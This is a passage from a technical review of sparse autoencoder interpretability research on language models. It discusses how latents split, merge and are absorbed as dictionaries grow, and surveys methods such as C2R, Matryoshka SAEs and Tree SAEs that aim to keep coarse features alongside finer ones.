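Leask and colleagues added the latents of a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured how the reconstruction error changed. Suppose an activation contains 2 units along some direction. If the smaller dictionary misses them, the squared error is 4, and adding a latent that supplies the 2 units reduces it to zero. If the smaller dictionary already supplies them, adding the same latent brings the total to 4 units and raises the squared error from zero to 4. A drop in error therefore indicates that the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and a rise indicates that it duplicates information already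 there.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so for each latent in the larger dictionary, they measured the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, latents below 0.7, which they called *novel latents*, tended to lower the error, and those above 0.7, which they called *reconstruction latents*, tended to raise it. For two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, the change came at about 0.4, so one model's threshold can't be reused for another.

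When they compared the GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents (43 per cent) in the larger one fell below the threshold. An early summary by the same team put the share of novel latents at about 35 per cent, without tying that figure to any pair of dictionaries. The summary also counted 657 for this pair, so the 35 per cent must describe something else, perhaps an average over several pairs.

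Some latents would fall below the threshold even if the dictionary had not grown, because two training runs never give identical results. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Chance differences between runs would therefore make about 6 per cent of latents look novel, far fewer than 43 per cent.

The threshold sorts latents only roughly. The team found that 628 of the 657 novel latents, which fall below the threshold, lowered the error when added alone, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents, which fall above it. About a third of the latents above the threshold therefore also bring new information.

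The larger dictionary's latent for "make sure", for example, had no close counterpart in the smaller one. On inputs where this latent fires, average error was higher than on other inputs by 0.293 for the larger dictionary and 0.589 for the smaller. The smaller dictionary was failing to reconstruct part of the activation, not just spreading "make sure" over several other latents. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its overall error by almost 10 per cent.

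Leask and colleagues next exchanged the reconstruction latents. They linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold. The links formed separate groups, such as one old latent connected to two new ones. In each group, they replaced the old latents with the new ones. A single swap almost always reduced the number of active latents and generally raised the error, but after they had added all the novel latents, the swaps improved the reconstruction on average. In this way they turned the dictionary of 768 latents into the one of 1,536, and continued through 3,072 and 6,144 to 12,288.

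The swaps suggest that a split mostly shortens the description of an activation and adds little information to it. The base64 case fits this, since each token now needs one specific latent where it might otherwise need a general latent and a second one for the detail. If splits did only this, they would be weak evidence that the model represents finer distinctions within a concept than the small dictionary could express. But the 281 reconstruction latents that also lowered the error show that some splits do more than shorten the description.

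### Latents with several parents, and what counts as new

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled more than one latent in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imagined model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary contains no information that the smaller one lacked, and it has no latent for blue. This is feature composition, and it has the same grid structure as the latents for "the". (They followed up the idea by training a further SAE on the decoder directions themselves.)

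Composition makes the threshold harder to interpret. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. A latent that combined three such directions, for "large blue square", would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$ with each and would count as novel, although it contains nothing new. But adding such a latent to a dictionary that already had all three parts would raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so few of them can be pure combinations of old latents.

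A latent can also count as novel when it represents a subtype of a concept the small dictionary already covered. Suppose a latent for dogs points along $p$ and a latent for collies points along $p + 2e$, where $p$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$. Every collie is a dog, but the collie latent would still count as novel at the GPT-2 threshold, though not at the Gemma threshold.

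He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran into this ambiguity in a larger model in *Llama Scope*. They trained 256 SAEs on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. In one of the smaller dictionaries, they picked a latent for historical events that harmed humanity. They collected similar latents, six from each of two small dictionaries and 24 from a large one. All 36 related to wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, far above chance, since the highest similarity among tens of thousands of random directions in a space of the same size was about 0.1. The large dictionary's greater share of the latents is not evidence of anything, because the researchers chose how many to take from each dictionary.

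The large dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit. The closest latent in the smaller dictionaries represented historical movements in general. He et al. conclude that wider dictionaries can learn entirely new features as well as frequent combinations of old ones. But Brexit is arguably a historical movement, so the Brexit latent could instead be the start of a split in the older one. Adding it to the small dictionary would show whether it contains new information, but even if it does, it could still represent a subkind of the older concept. One hand-picked family in one layer also can't show how common such latents are.

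Another way to follow a concept is to choose it in advance and measure how well the best single latent detects it as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues did this on eight datasets, with tasks such as telling positive from negative product reviews or identifying a text's language. Accuracy did not simply rise or fall with dictionary size, and the pattern differed across datasets, so enlarging a dictionary doesn't affect all coarse concepts in the same way.

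### Coarse latents that stay among finer ones

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found cases where a coarse latent remains after it splits, unlike in the base64 case. They studied text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector and are used mainly for search. Their embeddings came from the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers.

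They concentrated on dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. A latent for O-type stars, the hottest class of ordinary stars, appeared once in each, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 between every pair. A general latent for periodic signals also remained at all three sizes, while narrower latents appeared alongside it as the dictionary grew. One of these, for nearly periodic changes in the brightness of blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth), occurred only in the largest dictionary.

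The three dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained differed both in size and in how many latents could be active at once (16, 32 or 64). When the researchers kept that number at 16 and changed only the size, they found more than 1,100 sets of three nearly identical latents, one from each dictionary. The count fell sharply when they allowed more latents to be active. How many latents reappear in a larger dictionary therefore depends partly on how many can be active at once.

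Another of their examples shows how a search for nearest neighbours can produce a false family. One latent in the largest dictionary stood for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which describe the universe, and another for Lyman break galaxies. For both, the closest match in the smaller dictionaries was "luminous blue variables", a class of star. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the three were matched only because their abbreviations, LTB, LBG and LBV, are similar.

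They also tested whether family links are consistent across dictionary sizes by matching the smallest dictionary to the largest, both directly and through the middle one. In a clean hierarchy, both routes would find the same grandchildren. Some small sets agreed perfectly, but the overlap for the rest was mostly between 0 and 60 per cent. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that families don't form a tree, although the change in the number of active latents may account for some of the mismatch.

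O'Neill and colleagues then searched within a single dictionary for groups of broad and narrow latents, which they call *feature families*. They counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same abstract, relative to how often one of them fired, and discarded weak links. From the remaining links they built the strongest possible network without loops, and treated the more frequent latent in each linked pair as the parent. Removing the parents and repeating the procedure revealed further, overlapping families.

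A typical family had five to seven members. In astrophysics, parents and children fired together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children did, depending on the dictionary. The children therefore behave mostly like alternatives within a shared topic, and a paper on one child topic usually activates the parent too. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method somewhat favours ratios above 1, because it builds a network without loops by keeping the strongest links and dropping weaker ones between siblings, so a ratio of 1.2 is hardly evidence of a hierarchy. The astrophysics ratios are harder to dismiss. Between 23 and 41 per cent of latents belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for a clear shared meaning.

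### Four outcomes

The table sorts these findings by what happens to a latent, or to the concept it stands for, when the dictionary grows.

| Outcome | What it looks like | Example | Consequence for the coarse concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Each dictionary has one latent in nearly the same direction | O-type stars (O'Neill and colleagues) | The same direction still stands for it |
| Split | Several narrower latents lie close to one old latent | Base64 (Bricken and colleagues); periodic signals (O'Neill and colleagues) | Recoverable if the narrower latents cover all its cases; its own latent may go, as with base64, or stay, as with periodic signals |
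| Merged | One new latent lies close to two or more old ones | "The" in physics (Bricken and colleagues) | Each parent is recoverable if the new latents cover all its combinations; a true collapse would erase the boundary between the parents |
| New | No old latent lies close, and adding the latent lowers the small dictionary's error | "Make sure" (Leask and colleagues) | Existing concepts are unaffected, or one of them gains a subkind |

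None of these studies counted all four outcomes in the same dictionaries. For the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 43 per cent of latents count as novel and mostly belong in the last row, while the other 57 per cent are a mix of the first three rows. A split and a merger can also happen together, when a coarse latent divides into narrower ones that each have a second parent.

The first row needs a further check because cosine similarity compares only decoder directions. A coarse latent can keep its direction but stop activating on some of the inputs that used to activate it, as happens in absorption.

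## Does the coarse feature survive once finer ones exist?

Whether a coarse feature has survived depends on which of three things one means:

- a latent still fires on every case of the concept;
- the narrower latents have a component in common, which points in the coarse concept's direction;
- a linear probe can still read the concept from the model's activations.

Tests of whether the coarse feature survives can give different results because latents and their directions are part of the dictionary, while a probe is applied to the model's activations. If one latent fires on the whole concept, checking that latent is enough to detect the concept. A component shared by the finer latents' directions, or a successful probe, is some evidence that the model represents the concept. None of these three results shows that the model uses it.

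### Why a broad latent falls silent

Let $p$ be the direction of a parent concept, "starts with S", and $c$ the direction of a child, the word "short". Both are unit vectors, and they are perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, the child never occurs without the parent. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation is $p+c$ on "short" and $p$ on other words that start with S.

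The obvious dictionary has one latent along $p$ and another along $c$. On "short" both fire at strength 1, so L1 is 2. But a single latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, which also has length 1, can fire at strength $\sqrt2$ and contribute

$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2} = p+c.$$

The reconstruction is just as good, L1 is only 1.414, and one latent is active instead of two. The parent latent now has to stay inactive on "short", because it would otherwise add $p$ a second time.

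An ordinary encoder can produce this. With encoder vector $p-c$, the parent latent has value 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". With encoder vector $\sqrt2\,c$, the child latent has value 0 on other S-words and $\sqrt2$ on "short". The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so comparing decoder directions would not reveal that the parent latent is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues discovered this effect and named it feature absorption.

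Training has no reason to stop halfway. Suppose the parent latent fires on "short" at strength $1-a$, and the child latent supplies the missing part of $p$. Then L1 is

$$(1-a)+\sqrt{1+a^2},$$

which is 2 for $a=0$, 1.618 for $a=\tfrac12$ and 1.414 for $a=1$. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove that L1 is always lower with some absorption than with none. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it gains from full absorption too, because it can spend the freed place on something else. Chanin and colleagues had earlier given a similar proof in which the child's decoder direction may be longer than 1, so that L1 falls from 2 to 1.

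To test whether training produces this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child), present in 5 per cent of inputs, occur only together with another (the parent), present in 25 per cent. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on the parent's direction.

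Absorption was partial when the data were less tidy. When the parent feature's strength varied from input to input, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 in an example where both parent and child had strength 1. When the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67. A broad latent may therefore fire more weakly on some of its cases without stopping entirely, and a test that only checks whether it fires would miss this.

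If every instance of the parent concept also belongs to a child concept with a latent of this kind, the parent latent never fires. That would explain why the dictionary of 4,096 latents has none for base64 as a whole. It would also explain why a broad latent can disappear in a larger dictionary, whereas the frequency rule can explain only why narrow ones appear.

### What remains in the narrower directions

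Suppose the word "stone" has its own direction $c_2$, perpendicular to both $p$ and the direction of "short". The latents for "short" and "stone" then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and 0.707 with $p$. Even if no latent points along $p$ any more, a researcher can get close to it by averaging. In the mean of $k$ such directions, the $p$ parts add up while the perpendicular parts partly average out, so its cosine similarity with $p$ is

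$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/k}},$$

or 0.866 for three children and 0.953 for ten.

These figures assume that each child's own component is as large as the one it shares. If the activations are $p+s\,c_i$ instead, two children have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+s^2)$, and the mean of $k$ children has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/k}$ with $p$. For $s=3$, two children have a similarity of only 0.1, which few people would take as a sign that they are related. The mean of thirty children would still have a similarity of 0.877 with $p$, but only someone who already knew which thirty latents to average could find it.

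A parent can therefore leave a trace in its children's directions that a search for similar latents would miss. Even when found, the trace is ambiguous, because the mean of any group of latents lies close to whatever they share, whether or not the model represents that as a concept. A linear probe can help with both problems by providing an independent measurement of $p$.

### First letters in Gemma

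Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models with a spelling task. They gave a model a few worked examples, such as "tartan" starting with T, and then asked it for the first letter of another word. Gemma-2-2B does this well. They recorded its activation on that word, trained a probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest.

They compared these probes with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using its dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. No SAE's letter latents matched the probes in F1. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active latents, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

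One dictionary for layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a good "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. But this latent did not fire on the word "short", although the probe for S classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the S direction as the "starts with S" latent did on other words.

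To test whether the model relied on this contribution, the researchers zeroed one latent at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, so the model was using that latent's S component to spell the word.

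"Starts with S" does well in this model by the three strengths of survival. Ablation shows that the model uses it, at least on "short". The probes are good evidence that the model represents first letters in general. The finer concepts here are individual words, and the probes had not been trained on most of the words in the test set, so they must have relied on something that words with the same first letter share. Words would not share this in a network with random weights, which would give each new word an arbitrary vector.

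Recovering the letter from the dictionary's latents is harder. Chanin and colleagues tried combining up to 15 latents per letter. In one dictionary, L had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase, and using both raised F1 by about 0.08. Each further latent added less than 0.01, so a rule that combines only a few latents misses most of what absorption has spread across the dictionary.

The "short" latent also contains only a faint trace of the letter's direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.12, which corresponds to $s\approx8.3$. If other words had latents with an equally small share of S and nothing else in common, any two of them would have a similarity of about 0.014. The average of 68 such latents would be as close to the letter's direction as a single child is when $s=1$.

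Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is in four steps:

1. They chose the latents that together detect a letter, adding another only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03, so that an ordinary split would not count as absorption.
2. They collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired.
3. For each such word, they estimated how much the model's answer depended on each active latent.
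4. They counted the word as absorbed if the most important latent led the next by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was higher in the larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs for the Llama model.

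The effects of sparsity and dictionary size both fit the derivation. Stronger pressure to use few latents increases the benefit of dropping the parent, and a larger dictionary has room for more children. In this respect, a larger dictionary represents the coarse concept less well, even though it reconstructs the activations more accurately.

The measure can both undercount and overcount absorption. Chanin and colleagues regard it as an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point Gemma has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt. But the similarity threshold is loose. In a space of about 2,300 dimensions, like Gemma's, a random direction would pass it roughly one time in nine, though most of the absorbing latents scored between 0.05 and 0.15. The measure also removes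 whole latents, not just their letter component, so it is weaker evidence that the model uses that component than the experiment on "short" is.

Another experiment tested whether the letter latents could control the model's answer. The researchers switched off the latent for the correct letter and set the latent for a different letter to its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter when they used the best dictionaries. But it worked completely for some words and not at all for others, and it worked better with smaller dictionaries than with larger ones. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

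### Absorbing latents that are not children

The derivation assumes that the child's cases lie entirely inside the parent's. Zhang and colleagues checked this in their 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found that it almost never holds. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents they identified fired only where its parent latent did. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which these latents fired didn't begin with the relevant letter.

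In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the S latent missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent absorbed 306 of those. That latent fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of the tokens it fired on began with S. Zhang and colleagues describe the S latent as roughly "s near the start" and the other as "st anywhere". The two concepts overlap, and on tokens such as "stasis" the SAE uses the more specific one.

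A latent that carries the direction for "starts with S" but also fires on "estanding" is a problem for the simple derivation, because it adds that direction where it doesn't belong. In the toy experiment, absorption was weaker even when only 5 per cent of the child's cases lacked the parent. The model's own parent concept may be looser than the label, in which case "estanding", whose second letter is S, would partly belong to it. The letter experiments would then measure the model's closest concept to a first letter, which may not be the concept on the label.

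Absorption was also spread across more latents than the "st" example suggests. Most absorbing latents represented a word or stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", and each accounted for only about 1 per cent of the tokens its parent missed. In one dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents. The letter is only weakly recoverable from such a dictionary, because a rule that recovers it would have to list those latents and exclude the many tokens they fire on that start with other letters.

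A latent can miss a token for reasons other than absorption. Over all 36 SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed, although the share was 50 to 71 per cent in the larger and sparser TopK dictionaries. Other misses occurred because some L1 dictionaries had no latent for the letter, or because the model itself seemed to encode the letter weakly. Of the 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the parent latent missed, only 1 was absorbed.

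How a parent latent behaves depends heavily on L0, the number of latents that may fire. As L0 rose, the probability that a parent latent fired when its child did went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues interpret these three stages as absorption, proper nesting, and latents so broad that they mix several meanings. A coarse latent may therefore coexist with its children only when L0 is in the right range. In TopK SAEs, the encoder usually still gave the parent latent a positive score on absorbed tokens. In those cases, the parent didn't fire only because other latents scored higher, so the information was still available in the encoder.

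Zhang and colleagues saw similar gaps with categories of meaning. Lists such as weekdays and months often had their own latents, but in 60 per cent of cases these did not nest under the latent for a wider group such as "time", compared with 13 per cent for random subsets of the wider group. They did not test whether absorption was the cause, so the result shows only that the broad latents are unreliable, not that the model has stopped relating Monday to time.

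### When an optimal dictionary can hold both parent and child

Even if absorption provably lowers L1 in one arrangement, some other arrangement may still keep both parent and child. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. It uses the loss from the first section, including the L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, but lets the strengths of the latents take any non-negative values instead of computing them with an encoder.

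For two latents, A and B, the condition is easy to state. Let $z$ be the strength of A, with average $m$ over all inputs, and suppose that A is silent on some of them. Rescale its strength to

$$u=\frac{z-m}{m},$$

so that $u=-1$ whenever A is silent. Now look only at the inputs on which B is silent. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie between the smallest and the largest value that $u$ takes there. With more latents, each has a list of cosine similarities, and the negative of that list must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled activity of the dictionary while the latent is silent. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all those points.

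If A is a latent for labradors and B is a latent for dogs, then A is inactive whenever B is, because every labrador is a dog, and $u$ is always −1. The cosine similarity would then have to be exactly 1, making the two directions identical. A dictionary with distinct latents for a parent and its child is therefore never optimal, however the model represents the two concepts.

Absorption removes the conflict by turning the dog latent into one for "dogs other than labradors". When that latent is inactive, the labrador latent sometimes fires. If it fires at strength 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, $u$ ranges from −1 to 99 and any cosine similarity is allowed. Giving every breed its own latent also produces mutually exclusive categories. Dorrell concludes that absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

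The loss affects a coarse latent even when the dictionary has no latents for its subtypes. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. The broad latent in a small dictionary therefore already mixes the parent concept with its subtypes, so comparing it with later, finer latents doesn't cleanly show what happened to the coarse concept.

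He also asks whether splitting ever ends. If two latents fire on one activation, a single latent pointing from the decoder's offset to that activation would give the same reconstruction with a smaller L1. With enough latents, the best dictionary can therefore give each activation its own latent. It needs fewer only where activations lie in the same direction from the offset, or so close to it that encoding them would add more L1 penalty than it removes in reconstruction error. In this limit no coarse latent survives, even if the model represents and uses coarse concepts throughout.

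Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He checked 3,700 of its more active latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when he ran the SAE on French, German or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, one latent picked out French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was.

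The absence of violations on the training text doesn't rule out near-complete nesting. If just one in a thousand firings of the labrador latent occurred while the dog latent was inactive, $u$ would again reach 99 and the pair would pass. The condition therefore excludes strict nesting but allows a coarse latent that fires on nearly all of its children's cases, like the broad astrophysics latents that O'Neill and colleagues found. Meeting the condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

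Under some circumstances the same trade-off favours the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ children active at once, each with activation $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared direction and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to one another. Their loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent. Separate child latents cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct perfectly, while the parent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent is cheaper when

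$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

They also call this outcome absorption, although here the parent replaces the children. There is no such threshold when only one child is active at a time, because a child latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as the parent and leaves no reconstruction error. A coarse latent should therefore be most likely to survive where its subtypes often occur together and differ little, as several fruits might in a recipe.

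They also estimated directions for families of related nouns in the language model Pythia-160m and added them to its activations. Adding a family's direction made the model more likely to output the name of the parent category, and adding the reversed direction made it less likely. This is some evidence that the model uses what the nouns in a family have in common. But the directions for individual child nouns worked equally well, so the result doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on a separate parent direction.

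### Changing the penalty

If absorption comes from the loss, a different loss should bring the coarse latents back without any change to the model. Jin and colleagues designed cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R) to do this. L1 and TopK both apply to one activation at a time, and on a single activation, using one latent is always sparser than using two. C2R adds a penalty that depends on how latents behave across a whole batch of activations.

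For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_j\rVert_2\right)$$

to the loss, averaged over all latents. $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s strengths over the batch, $\lVert Z_i\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero.

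Suppose a batch contains 100 S-words, 20 of which are "short". Without absorption, the parent latent fires at 1 on all 100 and the child latent fires at 1 on the 20, so L1 is 120. With absorption, the parent latent fires on only 80 and the child latent fires at 1.414 on the other 20, so L1 falls to about 108. The sum of the two batch lengths instead rises with absorption, from $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{20}\approx14.5$ to $\sqrt{80}+\sqrt{40}\approx15.3$. The factor $\rho^2$ widens the gap, because it is 0 for the perpendicular directions and 0.5 for the pair after absorption.

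The proof that the batch lengths discourage absorption depends on a condition, which Jin and colleagues found was met in 88 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked. The condition is easiest to meet when the parent often occurs without the child. When the parent always occurs with some child, as seems to happen with base64, the proof no longer applies, and only the pressure to make directions less similar remains.

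The tests of C2R used dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 100 latents active per token. Most of the SAEs were Batch TopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations over a batch instead of a fixed number for each token. The table gives the absorption rates for first letters.

| Model and layer | Type of SAE | Absorption without C2R | Absorption with C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
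| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 (mean of five runs) | Batch TopK | 19.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | TopK | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Batch TopK | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | Batch TopK | 0.7% | 0.2% |

In the five runs on Gemma, C2R removed about two-thirds of the absorption, and the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions as well as before. An earlier method that only pushes similar decoder directions apart reduced absorption to 8.2 per cent, close enough to C2R's result that the difference could be chance. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduced it to 3.6 per cent, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

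The number of latents per letter fell only from 1.10 to 1.04, with overlapping margins of error. It was already close to its minimum of 1, so the experiment can't show whether C2R prevents broad concepts from splitting into families. The very low absorption rates for Qwen also suggest that no single figure should be treated as typical, since the same kind of SAE absorbed about twenty times as much in one 8-billion-parameter model as in another.

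Gemma was the same in the runs with and without C2R, but with C2R the first-letter latents fired on many words they had previously missed. The training objective was therefore responsible for much of the earlier failure to fire. A coarse latent that appears under C2R is also partly a product of its objective, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress separate features that happen to point in similar directions. For first letters, the probes and the ablation on "short" show independently that the model represents what the recovered latents track. Without such evidence for another coarse concept, recovering its latent by changing the penalty would not show that the model represents it.

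## Do dictionaries built to keep several levels find a hierarchy?

C2R keeps the ordinary flat list of latents and increases the penalty for dropping the coarse ones. Other researchers have changed the structure of the dictionary to include a place for coarse latents beside the fine ones. Such a dictionary should find both levels if the model holds both, and should fail or return nonsense if the model doesn't. Most of the published work tests only the first prediction.

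### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has a single list of latents, but its loss treats the start of the list as a smaller dictionary in its own right. Their main SAEs had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to reconstruct the activation without help from any later latent. If $M$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

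$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\Big\lVert x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i\le m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

plus a term that revives unused latents.

The earlier example of "short", with activation $p+c$ ($p$ for the initial S, $c$ for the word itself), shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in larger ones. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is $\lVert p+c\rVert^2=2$. If the S latent fires at strength 1, the error is $\lVert c\rVert^2=1$. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way, so letting the S latent fire reduces the total error by 1 but adds one active latent.

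The saving depends on a dictionary boundary falling between the two latents. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the error at every size is the same whether or not the broad latent fires, and absorption still uses one fewer active latent. The inner dictionaries also have the usual faults of small dictionaries. Dorrell's reasoning about dogs and labradors implies that their broad latents should contain a little of their subtypes' directions.

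Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial activations in which 20 features formed a tree and no child occurred without its parent. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only small overlaps. They then used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one for "Sue", one for "Lily" and one for female names that had no such gaps.

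The same contrast appeared in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 40 latents active on an average token, first-letter absorption was 0.49 for a Batch TopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The Batch TopK SAE needed about three latents per letter and the Matryoshka SAE one, so the nested loss reduced splitting as well as absorption. However, it also lowered explained variance from 72 to 70 per cent and increased training time by about 50 per cent. Because linear probes had already found first letters in Gemma's activations, these results are good evidence that one dictionary can hold a coarse concept together with its finer cases, as refinement requires.

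There is less evidence for most other concepts. The nested loss gave no clear advantage in models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know which facts about the board matter. Researchers also choose how strongly the loss favors coarse latents. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, reconstruction improved and absorption got worse.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Matryoshka and TopK SAEs at an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. The two reconstructed about equally well at full size, and the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed better when only the first part of the list of latents was kept. But its latents were harder to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. These predictions correlated less well with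 the real activations for Matryoshka latents than for TopK latents, although the average correlation was higher for the innermost Matryoshka latents (0.74) than for the full set (0.57). Bussmann and colleagues had found the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable, at a later layer and with ten times as much training data.

Peter and Søgaard also ranked the latents of an ordinary SAE by average squared activation and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. The remaining latents worked about as well as a smaller SAE trained from scratch, unless a very large share had been removed. Latents therefore have an order of importance that is unrelated to kinds and subkinds, so a place near the front of a Matryoshka dictionary doesn't make a latent the parent of later ones.

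### Latents with an assigned parent

A Matryoshka SAE has no links between individual latents, so researchers have to infer them afterwards, usually from which latents fire together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the links into the dictionary. Each latent in a Tree SAE has one parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary, or none, and it can fire only if that parent fires:

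$$f_i^*(x)=\begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ fires on } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss requires good reconstruction at every level. During training, the algorithm periodically moves unused latents to parents whose inputs have a large total error.

Cao and colleagues show that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. One latent with no apparent meaning fired on a fifth of all tokens, so almost any narrow latent looked like its child. Another fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired faintly wherever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Judged only by firing together, the political latent would count as a child of the time latent.

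They therefore added a condition on directions. They trained a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires, which gave a direction $d^*$, and scored the pair by

$$S=\min(d^*\!\cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^*\!\cdot d_{\text{parent}}).$$

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. For the political latent it was low, because the time latent contributed almost nothing.

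In tests on GPT-2 Small, a pair counted as hierarchical if both decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary closest to $d^*$. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the alternatives. They matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. But many of their latents were dead, and some assigned pairs still failed the new condition.

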